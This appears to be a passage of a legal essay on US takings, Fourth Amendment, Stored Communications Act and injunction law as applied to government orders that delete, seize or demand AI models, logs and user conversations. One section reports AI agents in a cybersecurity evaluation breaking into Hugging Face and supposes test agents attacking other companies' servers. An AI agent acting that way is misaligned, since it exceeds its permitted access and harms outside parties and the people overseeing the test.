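The government's best defence of a deletion order is necessity. As Japanese troops approached Manila in December 1941, the US Army destroyed several oil companies' terminals to keep them from the enemy. The government paid for the fuel and vehicles but not for the terminals, and the Supreme Court accepted this in *United States v. Caltex* (1952). The New Republic describes a similar decision from 1788, in which Pennsylvania's highest court refused to compensate a man named Sparhawk for his wartime losses.

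*Caltex* would fit an order to wipe a server while foreign agents were copying the weights from it, but it would fit much less well if officials feared what customers might do with the model next year. Even in an emergency, the company could offer to disconnect the machines or seal one copy in a government vault. If either step would have removed the danger, deleting the last copy was not necessary.

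Recent cases about police damage have made the law less certain. In *Pena v. City of Los Angeles* (2025), the Ninth Circuit denied compensation for a print shop that police wrecked with tear gas during a standoff with an armed fugitive, because the officers had acted reasonably and the destruction was necessary for public safety. The Seventh Circuit goes further and requires no compensation for any destruction under the police power, the government's general authority to protect the public, according to Reason's *Police destroyed their homes and businesses* (2026). It applied that rule to Amy Hadley, whose Indiana home police had ransacked by mistake.

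The Fifth Circuit rejected such a broad exemption in another case, *Baker v. City of McKinney*, but still overturned a jury's award of nearly $60,000 (Sotomayor, 2024). On 19 October 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Hadley's and Pena's cases (*Order List*, 2026). In a related case about impounded cars, Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Gorsuch, expressed "serious concerns" about the Seventh Circuit's approach but wanted lower courts to consider the question further.

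An AI company suing the United States would face the Federal Circuit's version of the exemption, because that court hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims. In *AmeriSource v. United States* (2008), prosecutors had seized an innocent wholesaler's medicines as evidence against someone else and kept them until they expired. The Federal Circuit refused to compensate the wholesaler. Prosecutors investigating a cyberattack could rely on that ruling if they held a company's servers for a year while the models on them went out of date.

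### Dangerous property and wrongdoing

The government can also argue that nobody ever had a right to use property in a way that endangers others. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia order owners to cut down ornamental cedars that carried a disease fatal to apple crops, and did not require the state to pay for the trees.

A more recent case involved bump stocks, which let a rifle fire rapidly. In 2018 a federal agency classified them as illegal machine guns and told owners to destroy or surrender them. The Federal Circuit denied compensation in *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), reasoning that the machine gun ban had limited the owners' rights from the start. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the ban did not cover bump stocks.

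An AI company could distinguish *McCutchen* because no comparable federal law bans possessing model weights. It would also have the stronger argument on nuisance if most people used its model for translation and programming. The diseased cedars threatened the orchards just by being there, whereas a model does harm only when someone misuses it, and a filter may prevent that. A model built solely to write attacks would be much easier to compare with the cedars.

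Officials have already made companies delete models, but as a penalty for how the companies obtained their data. In 2021 the photo app company Everalbum settled Federal Trade Commission charges that it had misled users about facial recognition and about deleting their photos. It agreed to delete the models it developed with those photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to a similar term in a case about data collected from children without proper parental consent.

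Both companies consented, so no court had to decide whether deletion was a taking. If one had, the government would probably have won. The government does not have to pay for property it acquires through a lawful forfeiture, as the Supreme Court held in *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), and a company has a weak claim to what it gained by deception. That reasoning does not cover an emergency order against a developer that obtained its data lawfully and built a model that turned out to be dangerous. It is also less persuasive when the unlawful data made up a tiny part of the training set, since a fine or partial retraining might be enough to remedy the violation.

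### When the order itself was unlawful

Traditionally, a company's claim for compensation from the United States was weakest when officials had no right to act. Courts treated an unauthorised seizure as the official's own wrong, for which the government did not have to pay.

The eviction litigation changed the test for many cases. The landlords who sued in July 2021 claimed that the ban had taken their property. A month later the Supreme Court found that the CDC had almost certainly exceeded its powers. Government lawyers, who had spent months defending the ban as lawful, then argued that it was too unlawful to be a taking. The Federal Circuit's *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024) rejected that argument 2–1. An unlawful act can still count as the government's own if officials:

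- acted within the normal scope of their duties, for example by applying a statute in good faith;
- did not violate an explicit prohibition or some other clear sign that Congress opposed the taking.

The CDC met both conditions. Its job was to stop the spread of disease, other judges had accepted its reading of the law, and Congress had extended the eviction ban for a month.

The full Federal Circuit declined to rehear *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* in June 2025. Judge Timothy Dyk dissented, quoting eight Supreme Court opinions, the earliest from 1903, to show that officials need actual legal authority. Judge Raymond Chen agreed with the result but found the dissent's reading reasonable and asked the Supreme Court for guidance. The government twice obtained more time to appeal, then let the deadline of 3 November 2025 pass. The case was due to return to the Court of Federal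 Claims, which would decide what each landlord is owed. Poist cites the original dissent's estimate that the total could exceed $50 billion.

*Darby* binds the Court of Federal Claims, but not every judge has been persuaded by its other holding, that a ban on evictions can be a physical taking. In August 2026 a federal judge in Seattle dismissed landlords' claims over similar state and city bans, according to Law360's *Wash. Landlords' COVID-19 Eviction Moratorium Suit Tossed*.

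Where the APA is unavailable, as it mostly is for export controls, an AI company seeking to block an order must show that the order violates a specific statutory prohibition. Under *Darby*, proof of such a violation would help defeat the company's claim for compensation. A company with only a close argument about a vague statute would struggle to get an injunction but could more easily claim compensation. Evidence of retaliation would also help defeat a compensation claim, because officials who act out of spite are not applying a statute in good faith.

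Owners would face the same problem if a president seized their data centres after Congress had refused to allow it. *Darby* distinguishes an earlier case in which landowners got nothing because Congress had twice rejected the purchase of their land for a military base. The steel companies' success in 1952 does not settle whether owners can recover compensation, because the Supreme Court upheld the injunction partly on the ground that this was in doubt.

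### A worked valuation

Just compensation normally means fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. In June 2026, the Supreme Court allowed local governments to pay far less after tax foreclosures. *Supreme Court Issues Terrible Takings Decision in Pung v. Isabella County* (Somin, 2026) strongly criticised the ruling. A company that owed no tax could reasonably argue that it was still owed fair market value.

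Suppose the government takes over a data centre with 100,000 chips for 30 days, and separately orders a company to delete a model permanently. Chips rent for $2 an hour. The model cost $1 billion to train and test and would take four months to replace. It earns a profit of $500 million a month and will be obsolete in a year. Ignoring interest, the main figures are:

| What is measured | Calculation | Amount |
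|---|---|---|
| Rent for the data centre | 100,000 chips × 720 hours × $2 | $144 million |
| Cost of replacing the model | Computing, staff, data and testing | $1 billion |
| Income lost with the model | 12 months × $500 million | $6 billion |
| Most a buyer would pay for the model | $1 billion + 4 months × $500 million | $3 billion |

The data centre is fairly easy to value because companies rent chips every day. The parties would mostly argue about the hourly rate. If customers on long contracts pay $1.50 an hour, the government would offer $108 million. But in *United States v. General Motors* (1945), which involved part of a warehouse, the Supreme Court based compensation on the market rate for short occupancy, which can be higher than the long-term rate.

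The rent may not cover the profits a company loses while its models are offline. Courts usually award nothing for harm to a business when the government takes the property it uses. In *Mitchell v. United States* (1925), a family that grew a special variety of corn was paid for its land but not for the ruined business. *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949) is a partial exception. The Army took over a laundry for more than three years, and the Supreme Court required payment for any lasting loss in the value of its customer routes. An AI company whose customers left for good during a seizure could make the same claim, though it would be harder to prove after only 30 days.

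The two valuations of the model differ by $5 billion. Replacement cost leaves out the four months in which the company has nothing to sell, while lost income ignores the company's ability to train another model and counts money that its brand, engineers and chips helped to earn. A sensible buyer would combine the two methods and pay at most $3 billion for the model, because it could instead spend $1 billion on a replacement and lose $2 billion in profit during the four-month wait.

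The government would argue for replacement cost and cite *Mitchell* against the rest of the claim. The company would answer that it was using income only as evidence of what the weights would sell for. Replacement cost can also be the higher figure. If the model earned only $50 million a month, its income for the year would be $600 million, and nobody would spend $1 billion to replace it.

The danger that prompted the order can also reduce the award. If existing safety law would have kept the original model off the market for its first six months, a buyer could train a replacement before sales began without losing income. The most the buyer would pay for the original then falls from $3 billion to $1 billion.

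## Demands for logs, weights and user data

An AI company forced to hand over its weights might later win compensation, but it would usually rather stop the handover. Its main constitutional argument would rest on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), officials conduct a search if they physically intrude on a protected area to get information, or if they violate an expectation of privacy that society considers reasonable. They seize property if they meaningfully interfere with someone's possession of it.

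A company has Fourth Amendment rights in its own offices, servers and records, including model weights that it keeps secret. Its users may also have rights in the conversations it stores, but the company cannot always assert those rights for them. In 2017 a federal judge in Seattle held that Fourth Amendment rights are personal and dismissed a claim that Microsoft had brought on behalf of customers whose data the government was secretly collecting. An AI company has a stronger argument when it relies on its own rights or on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that restricts what it may disclose.

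### Five kinds of demand

Officials can seek information in several ways, and the showing they need depends on which they choose.

| Demand | What officials must show | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary request | Nothing | No legal penalty |
| Subpoena | A lawful inquiry and a reasonably specific, relevant request | The agency must usually ask a court to enforce it |
| Administrative order | A statute that authorises it | Penalties may start at the deadline |
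| Warrant | Probable cause and a particular description, approved by a judge | Officers can search anyway, or the court can punish the refusal |
| Emergency entry | An urgent danger that leaves no time for a warrant | Officers can enter by force, and a judge reviews it later |

A company that freely agrees to a government request gives up any Fourth Amendment objection to what it agreed to. In June 2026, Anthropic promised government testers early access to its new models, so it would have little basis for challenging their use of that access as an unlawful search.

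An agency can issue a subpoena without suspecting the company of anything. To get a search warrant in a criminal case, officials must convince a judge that there is a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime. Regulators can also seek an inspection warrant, which is easier to get. Under *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), a case about housing inspections, they need to show only that the inspection follows reasonable standards.

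### A chance for review before compliance

Los Angeles required hotels to keep their guests' details for 90 days and show them to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused could go to jail for six months. Motel operators challenged the rule and won 5–4 at the Supreme Court in *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015).

In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court assumed that the city could inspect hotel records without an ordinary criminal warrant. It still struck down the city's inspection rule because hotel owners had no opportunity to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before they faced punishment for refusing it. The same reasoning would apply to an AI company that faced fines for missing a deadline before any judge had considered its objections.

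Under *Patel*, officials need only offer the owner an opportunity for review, and a hearing takes place only if the owner objects. An officer can hand over a subpoena on the spot. An officer who reasonably suspects that the owner will tamper with the records can seize them until a judge rules, according to Inside Privacy's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Ordinance Authorizing Warrantless Searches of Hotel Records*. For an AI company, the equivalent would be an order to preserve its logs while the two sides argue about who may read them.

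### Data that users give to a company

Under the third-party doctrine, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in 1976 and to dialled phone numbers in 1979. Applied strictly, it would remove that protection from every conversation with a chatbot.

The Supreme Court limited the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators had obtained 127 days of Timothy Carpenter's phone location records with a court order that required less evidence than a warrant. The Court held 5–4 that they needed a warrant, because the records revealed so much about his life and people can hardly avoid creating them. It expected that subpoenas would still be enough in the overwhelming majority of investigations. It also distinguished this personal data from "a corporation's own books",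 which helps an agency that wants a company's internal records.

The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a 2019 robbery at a Virginia credit union obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to find every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the crime. Google first supplied an hour of location data on 19 users, without names. The police chose nine and got two hours of their movements, then obtained the identities of three, including Okello Chatrie.

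On 29 June 2026 the Court held 6–3 that the police had conducted a search. The government argued that two hours of location data revealed little and that Chatrie had chosen to turn the tracking on. Justice Elena Kagan answered that whether police conduct is a search does not depend on what it finds, and that people do not give up their privacy by using a phone in ordinary ways. She compared the location records to "emails, documents, photographs, or calendars", which users regard as their own even when Google stores them. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but reasoned that the data was Chatrie's property. The Court left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid.

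*Chatrie* does not settle whether the Fourth Amendment protects chatbot conversations. Best Lawyers cautions that the case concerns location, and that the better authority on content is *United States v. Warshak* (2010), in which the Sixth Circuit required a warrant for stored emails. Before *Chatrie*, Colorado's highest court had required a warrant to find everyone who had searched for a particular term, but Pennsylvania's had not, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*.

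Courts will probably protect chatbot conversations. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) predicts that courts will more readily protect material that users treat as their own or that reveals their personal activities. Chatbot conversations fit both descriptions, because users can usually reopen and delete them, and they often cover users' health, work and politics. The government's best argument is that chatbot users want the company's system to use what they type, whereas Chatrie did not particularly want Google to use his location. But people who send an email also want the provider's system to process it.

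### The Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act protects users regardless of how far courts extend *Chatrie*. An agency can subpoena basic account details, such as a name and payment method. For more detailed records that do not reveal what anyone wrote, it generally needs a court order based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation.

The rules for contents are stricter. The government needs a warrant to make an electronic communication service, such as an email provider, hand over messages up to 180 days old. The Act's text allows a subpoena or court order for some other stored content, but *Warshak* held that part unconstitutional.

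Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that both prompts and answers are contents. Courts have treated exchanges between a browser and a website as electronic communications for over 20 years, even though no person is at the other end. The government seems to agree. In 2025 Homeland Security agents cited the Act to get a warrant for a ChatGPT user's account. They identified the user by a prompt about Sherlock Holmes meeting Q from *Star Trek*. Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent who applied may have just reused a template.

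The warrant requirement is a serious obstacle for a safety regulator. Investigators obtain these warrants under the rules of criminal procedure, so a civil agency would normally have to involve the FBI or another criminal investigator.

The Act's emergency provision also lets a company give contents to the government if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. If a user appeared to be planning to disable a hospital's computers that night, the company could send the relevant conversations to the FBI immediately. But the provision only permits disclosure, so an agency cannot use it to compel a company. It also does not cover an incident that threatens only money or software.

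### Urgent danger, regulated industries and special needs

The government can search without a warrant in an emergency. The Supreme Court preserved this exception in *Chatrie*, as it had in *Carpenter*, where it gave bomb threats, active shootings and child abductions as examples. The exception lasts only as long as the emergency. In *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), officials could enter a burning shop without a warrant and return a few hours later to look for the cause, but they needed a warrant or the owner's consent to come back weeks later. Investigators could demand logs without a warrant while AI agents were still attacking someone's servers, but would need ordinary legal process once the attack was over and the evidence was safe.

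Officials can sometimes inspect businesses in closely regulated industries without a warrant or prior review. The Supreme Court has recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. Little wrote in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required* that *Patel* appeared to narrow this exception.

AI development meets part of the test for the closely regulated industry exception. In *Patel*, the Court said that running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to the public, and the government could more easily show such a risk from advanced AI models. But the exception also depends on a history of government oversight so close that anyone entering the business expects inspections. AI development has no such history, and developers need no federal licence to train a model.

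Even in a closely regulated industry, *New York v. Burger* (1987) allows warrantless inspections only if the government has a substantial interest in the regulation, the warrantless inspections are necessary, and the law limits inspectors' discretion about when and what they search. A one-off order to a single company would have particular trouble meeting the last condition, while a law that set up regular inspections of AI laboratories would have a better chance.

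Under the "special needs" doctrine, courts also allow some searches without a warrant for purposes other than ordinary law enforcement. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld drug and alcohol tests for railway workers after serious accidents. The tests were meant to prevent accidents, and traces of alcohol would have disappeared while officials applied for a warrant.

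An agency investigating an AI incident could make a similar argument about logs that the company's systems automatically overwrite. But the company can preserve logs for as long as a judge needs, which isn't possible with alcohol in the blood. Another difference is that the railway industry was heavily regulated. In *Ferguson v. Charleston* (2001), the Court ruled against a hospital that tested pregnant patients for cocaine and gave the results to the police. An agency that planned to share the logs with prosecutors would face the same objection.

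The government might also cite national security, an issue *Carpenter* expressly left open. But in a 1972 case about wiretaps on suspected domestic radicals, the Supreme Court required a warrant even though the government claimed a threat to national security. The Court did not decide what rule applies to foreign powers, so the government would have a stronger argument if it had evidence that a foreign intelligence service was controlling the agents.

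### Is copying weights a seizure?

Copying a file leaves the owner with the original, so it may not interfere with possession. In *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who wrote down the serial numbers of stereo equipment had not seized anything. The government could argue that copying a model's weights is likewise only recording numbers.

The company would reply that possession includes the right to keep others out, and that most of the value of secret weights comes from that right. In *Chatrie*, Gorsuch cited a Colorado ruling that police had meaningfully interfered with a man's possession of his search history by copying it. He wrote only for himself, but his reasoning fits weights well because a copy can do almost everything the original can. That makes the copy valuable to a competitor, unlike a stereo's serial number.

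The dispute over whether copying data is a seizure will not matter in most cases. If officials enter a company's servers to find and copy the weights, they have conducted a search, and the Fourth Amendment applies whether or not the copying is also a seizure. The dispute matters when they copy an encrypted file without opening it, or when they already hold the weights lawfully and copy them again for a different purpose.

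### A demand with a 24-hour deadline

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was using in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Suppose another company's agents do something similar during an internal test, and the company shuts them down. The next day, a federal agency orders the company to hand over the agents' logs, the model's weights and 30 days of all user conversations within 24 hours, or pay daily fines.

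The company should first ask which statute authorises the order. The Defense Production Act lets the president gather information by subpoena or inspection, and President Biden used it in 2023 to require developers to report on large training runs. But the information must help to carry out that Act, so the agency would have to explain how a break-in relates to defence supplies.

If the agency has the authority, it should get most of the logs. They are the company's own records of an internal test, they are plainly relevant, and no customer's privacy is at stake. A judge might let the company remove unrelated experiments and might forbid the agency from sharing trade secrets. The 24-hour deadline would be lawful if the company could get a ruling before the fines began. If some agents were still active on other companies' servers, the agency could demand immediate access to the logs needed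 to stop them.

The case for demanding the weights is much weaker. Investigators may need to run the model to learn why it attacked, but they could do that under supervision on the company's own computers. Having their own copy would not help them stop an attack, and it would give thieves another place to steal the weights. A judge would probably order the company to preserve that version of the model and let investigators test it.

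Prosecutors with a warrant would have a better chance of obtaining the weights. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court let police search a student newspaper for photographs of a violent protest, although they did not suspect the newspaper of a crime. But the main federal hacking law punishes intentional break-ins, so prosecutors might struggle to show probable cause that anyone had committed a crime if no person had told the agents to attack.

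The agency should not get the conversations, because the Act requires a warrant and no judge should issue one for everything that every user wrote in a month. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit held that a geofence warrant was an unconstitutional general warrant, meaning one that lets officials search without a specific target. Stanford CIS (2025) similarly argued that warrants to identify everyone who used a search term are inherently overbroad. The agency's request would cover far more people, and the users had nothing to do with an internal test. Removing their names would probably not make the request valid, since Google's first disclosures in *Chatrie* had no names either.

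A narrower request could succeed. If the logs showed that three customers had exchanged messages with the agents during the attack, criminal investigators could seek a warrant for those customers' conversations from that period.

### Going to court before the deadline

A criminal defendant can often keep illegally obtained evidence out of a trial. This does not help a company that never faces charges, and courts generally do not exclude such evidence from civil cases. Even Chatrie may gain nothing from his victory, because the trial judge admitted the location data on the ground that the police relied on their warrant in good faith, and the Fourth Circuit may allow that again. Courts also do not exclude evidence just because it was obtained in violation of the Stored Communications Act.

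The company therefore needs to challenge the demand before it hands anything over. It can ask a court to cancel (quash) or narrow a subpoena. If it faces an order backed by fines, it can seek an injunction and a temporary restraining order suspending the fines until a judge rules. In *Patel*, the Supreme Court repeated that people subject to a law authorising warrantless searches can sue to block it. A warrant is harder to challenge in advance because a judge has already approved it. In 2017 New York's highest court held that Facebook could not appeal a judge's refusal to quash 381 warrants for users' accounts.

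If the company has already complied, it can ask for the files back. In *Church of Scientology v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a dispute over tapes was not moot even though the government already had them, because a judge could still order the government to return or destroy its copies. Users can also sue the United States for at least $10,000 each over a wilful violation of the Stored Communications Act, which should make an agency cautious about demanding millions of people's conversations.

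Users depend heavily on the company's willingness to object to demands for their data. The police in *Chatrie* first sought further data on all 19 users, and Justice Jackson noted that they narrowed the request only because Google insisted. According to Pfefferkorn, OpenAI's policy requires a warrant or its equivalent for user content, while xAI's also mentions subpoenas. A company negotiating with the government over its next model may be less willing to insist on a warrant, and its users may never learn that it could have done so.

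## Restraining orders and injunctions after Trump v. CASA

An AI company that sues before its deadline can usually get everything it needs from an order that protects only itself. Its customers and competitors may need protection too, but since June 2025 federal judges have had less power to help anyone who has not sued.

### What the Supreme Court decided

A universal injunction bars the government from enforcing a policy against anyone, including people who are not in the lawsuit. *Trump v. CASA* began with a January 2025 executive order that denied citizenship to some children born in the United States to parents who were there unlawfully or temporarily. Judges in Maryland, Massachusetts and Washington State each blocked the order for everyone. The government asked the Supreme Court to narrow the injunctions but did not ask it to rule on citizenship.

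In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), six justices held that universal injunctions probably exceed the power Congress has given federal courts. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the Court that the Judiciary Act of 1789, which gave the courts power over suits "in equity", covers only remedies similar to those of the English Court of Chancery at the time. Chancery generally gave relief only to the parties before it, and Barrett found no American universal injunctions before the twentieth century. One study counted about 127 between 1963 and 2023, and judges issued about 25 more in the first hundred days of President Trump's second term.

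The challengers cited the "bill of peace", which let Chancery settle a group's claims in one suit. Barrett answered that such groups were small and that the result bound every member, win or lose. By contrast, the government had to win every case to avoid a universal injunction. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, saw no real harm to the government when courts stopped it from enforcing an order she considered plainly unconstitutional.

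A judge can still give the plaintiff "complete relief", even if others happen to benefit. Barrett's example was a neighbour who plays loud music all night. An order to turn it down helps the whole street, but only the person who sued can enforce it. The Court left the three injunctions in place but partially stayed them. Notice & Comment's *What Trump v. CASA Means for the Future of Universal Relief* explains that the stays came with several qualifications and suspended the injunctions only where they gave the plaintiffs more than complete relief.

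### Protecting people who have not sued

The most direct substitute is a class action, in which a few plaintiffs sue for everyone in the same position. They must show that the class is too large for its members to sue together, that its members share legal or factual questions, that their own claims are typical, and that they will represent the others adequately. Less than two weeks after *CASA*, a federal judge in New Hampshire provisionally certified a class of affected children and blocked the citizenship order for all of them. Plaintiffs who need urgent relief can also rely on *A.A.R.P. v. Trump* (2025), in which the Supreme Court held that a judge may temporarily protect a proposed class before deciding whether to certify it.

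Justice Samuel Alito warned in *CASA* that careless class certification would bring universal injunctions back under another name. In January 2026, the Eighth Circuit suspended an injunction won by six people who had watched and protested against immigration operations around Minneapolis. They had sued on behalf of everyone who did or would do the same, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Eighth Circuit Suspends Injunction Related to Federal Immigration Enforcement in Minnesota* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Limits on ICE Agents in Minnesota Blocked by Appeals Court* (2026) reported that the court acted partly because the protests and the officers' actions varied so much. AI developers whose models and safeguards differ could run into the same objection.

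States can sometimes obtain broader relief because their own losses cross state lines. In the citizenship cases, they argued that families move, so an order covering only some states would leave officials checking where each child was born before paying benefits. The Supreme Court left that argument to the lower courts. The Ninth Circuit accepted it in July 2025 and the First Circuit in October, and both upheld injunctions protecting everyone. A state that had lost access to an AI model would find the argument harder to make, because an order covering its own agencies would probably restore that access in full.

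An association can seek an injunction for its members, but *CASA* left open whether the injunction protects members that the complaint does not identify. It is therefore safer for a trade group to name them. Some AI companies might refuse to be named, since a company negotiating with the government may not want officials to see its name in a lawsuit.

The APA may offer the broadest relief. It requires courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action and lets them postpone an action's effective date during review. *CASA* expressly did not decide whether the APA allows vacatur, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh expected challengers to use the APA this way. In August 2025 the Supreme Court left in force a ruling that vacated federal guidance on health research grants, without settling whether vacatur may protect people who were not parties to the case. Justice Neil Gorsuch has argued that the words "set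 aside" do not authorise vacatur. For now, a company with an APA claim can ask a judge to suspend the order, which would protect everyone it covers. That option is mostly unavailable against export controls.

### One company, its customers and its competitors

*CASA* makes almost no difference when a government order targets one company. If Anthropic had sued over the June export order and won, an injunction barring the Commerce Department from enforcing the order against Anthropic would have been complete relief. The company could then have restored Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, who would have benefited like the neighbours in Barrett's example. But those users could not have enforced the injunction, and they would have lost its protection if Anthropic had settled.

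A suit by a single customer is harder. Suppose Legion LegalTech had won an injunction in June. The judge could have stopped Commerce from penalising Anthropic for serving Legion, but Anthropic, which was not a party, could still have refused to serve it. Legion might have argued that only restoring access for everyone would help it, because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in *CASA* that such relief is proper only when it is "all but impossible" to help the plaintiff alone. Anthropic later reopened Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, so it could probably have added Legion to such a list.

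A customer class would have a better chance of wide relief. Thousands of businesses would easily satisfy the size requirement, and their claims would share the question of whether Commerce had the power to issue the order. Even if the class won, its members would regain access only if Anthropic chose to turn the model back on.

*CASA* matters most when the government restricts a whole industry. Suppose an agency orders all eight developers of the most capable American models to withdraw those models for 60 days, and two of the developers sue and win an injunction. The injunction would protect only those two. The other six could not treat the judgment as binding on the government, because the Supreme Court lets the federal government reargue the same issue against a new opponent. They would also be too few for a class action, since courts often look for about 40 members. They would have to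 join the lawsuit or file their own.

Eight large companies can afford that, and each would have a strong reason to act, because the two winners would be selling their models while their competitors' were offline. The rule would hurt a small developer with no legal department more. If the order were subject to the APA, however, one company could ask the judge to suspend it for all eight. The choice of statute could therefore affect the industry more than *CASA* does.

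Government purchasing rules raise the same problem. In January 2026 Hegseth instructed that every Department of War contract for AI services allow any lawful use of the technology. Anthropic's victory in California protected the company from retaliation but did not change the terms offered to other suppliers.

### Harm that money cannot repair

Lost sales can count as irreparable harm when a company cannot recover them from the government, but the company needs evidence of how much it will lose. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that revenue from defence contractors and related clients would fall by 50 to 100 percent if the government's measures took effect again. The government offered nothing to rebut that estimate.

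Government lawyers pointed out that Anthropic was still speaking freely, had risen in value and had not yet lost its federal contracts. Judge Rita Lin replied that this was because her preliminary injunction had protected the company for five months. Other companies that win early relief will probably face the same argument, that doing well since then shows they never needed it.

The company's case is weaker where compensation is available. If officials take over a data centre for a month, they can later pay the market rent, so a judge may see little need to stop them. The case is stronger against an order to erase the only copies of a model's weights, because the company may be unable to recreate the same model at any price.

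Lost speech is the easiest harm to classify as irreparable. In *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), a case about government employees fired over party loyalty, three justices wrote that even a brief loss of First Amendment freedom is irreparable harm, and courts have followed them since. Lin applied that principle to Anthropic. In April the D.C. Circuit saw no proof of such harm, so a company should submit evidence of specific statements that it or others withheld.

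### Delay and *xAI v. Ellison*

A company can weaken its claim of urgent harm by waiting too long to sue. Minnesota enacted its ban on AI "nudification" on 7 May 2026, and the law took effect on 1 August. It forbids companies to let users turn a photograph of an identifiable person into a realistic image showing an intimate body part that the original doesn't show. Each violation can cost up to $500,000.

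Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued Attorney General Keith Ellison on 27 July, arguing that the ban violated the First Amendment. It requested emergency relief two days later. Judge Donovan Frank refused a TRO on 31 July in a two-page *Order* (2026). He reasoned that xAI's waiting almost three months and then filing three days before the deadline suggested the harm was "not immediate". He first had the two sides discuss keeping the status quo until a hearing on the ordinary schedule. When they could not agree, he set an expedited hearing for 19 August.

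Frank denied a preliminary injunction on 4 September. He wrote that xAI would have acted more quickly if it had "genuinely feared irreparable harm", according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). He also found that the public interest strongly favoured the state, partly because the legislature had passed the law almost unanimously. He did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law*, 2026). Grok had already changed in Minnesota by then, according to *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026).

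Frank had recent authority for his view of delay. In February 2026, the Eighth Circuit refused to block Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes because a state legislator had waited 16 months before asking (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026). But three months is much shorter, and a company may need some of that time to study a new law and prepare evidence.

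xAI appealed the same day. Frank refused to block the law during the appeal, again citing delay, according to Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit granted the injunction that he had refused (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to a CBS Minnesota report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

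The appeals judges may have rejected Frank's finding on delay, or they may have thought xAI's speech claim strong enough to outweigh it. The Eighth Circuit held in *Minnesota Citizens Concerned for Life v. Swanson* (2012) that a plaintiff who shows a probable First Amendment violation has generally met the other requirements too. A company without a speech claim cannot count on the same leniency. Other makers of image tools also cannot assume they are protected, because xAI had asked the court to bar enforcement only against xAI.

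This dispute is less likely to arise with most emergency orders, because they take effect immediately. Anthropic sued six days after its designation, and Legion sued eleven days after the export order. But a company that negotiates for two months before suing may have to explain why the harm has become urgent. It can reduce that risk by asking officials in writing, on the first day, to suspend the order during the talks. If they refuse, the letter shows that the company treated the harm as urgent from the start.

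### Weighing an uncertain catastrophe

A judge must also consider what could happen if the court blocks the order. In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit expressed the choice as a formula. A court should grant the injunction if

*P* × *H*ₚ > (1 − *P*) × *H*ₔ

where *P* is the probability that the plaintiff will win the case, *H*ₚ is the plaintiff's irreparable harm without an injunction, and *H*ₔ is the defendant's irreparable harm with one.

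Suppose a withdrawal order will cost a company $200 million before trial, and the company has a 70 percent chance of winning. The company's side of the formula is 70 percent of that cost, or $140 million. The government fears a cyberattack that would cost $100 billion. If restoring the model adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of the attack, the expected harm is $100 million. The government's side is 30 percent of that, or $30 million, so the company gets its injunction. If the added chance is 1 in 100, the government's side is $300 million and the company loses. The result changes when the added chance is about 1 in 214, and nobody can estimate the risk of a new kind of attack that precisely.

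The formula also gives less weight to the harm from the attack when the government is more likely to lose in court, although hospitals would suffer just as much if the official had lacked authority to prevent it. Supporters of deference can fairly say that this undercounts the danger. The Supreme Court made the opposing argument in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS*, the eviction case, when it said that agencies may not act unlawfully even for desirable ends. On that view, a judge who is confident that an order is illegal should give little weight to the good it might do.

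Judges usually look for evidence of a particular danger and a reason to think the order would reduce it, instead of calculating in this way. Lin found neither in Anthropic's case, and she noted that the government had identified no harm from five months under the preliminary injunction. That is good evidence against a claim of constant or immediate danger, but weak evidence about rare disasters. A disaster with a 1 percent chance of happening each year would not happen in more than 99 percent of five-month periods.

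Legislative support can also affect the balance. Frank gave weight to the Minnesota legislature's almost unanimous vote for the law. An official who withdraws a model in one afternoon under an old, general statute cannot claim the same support.

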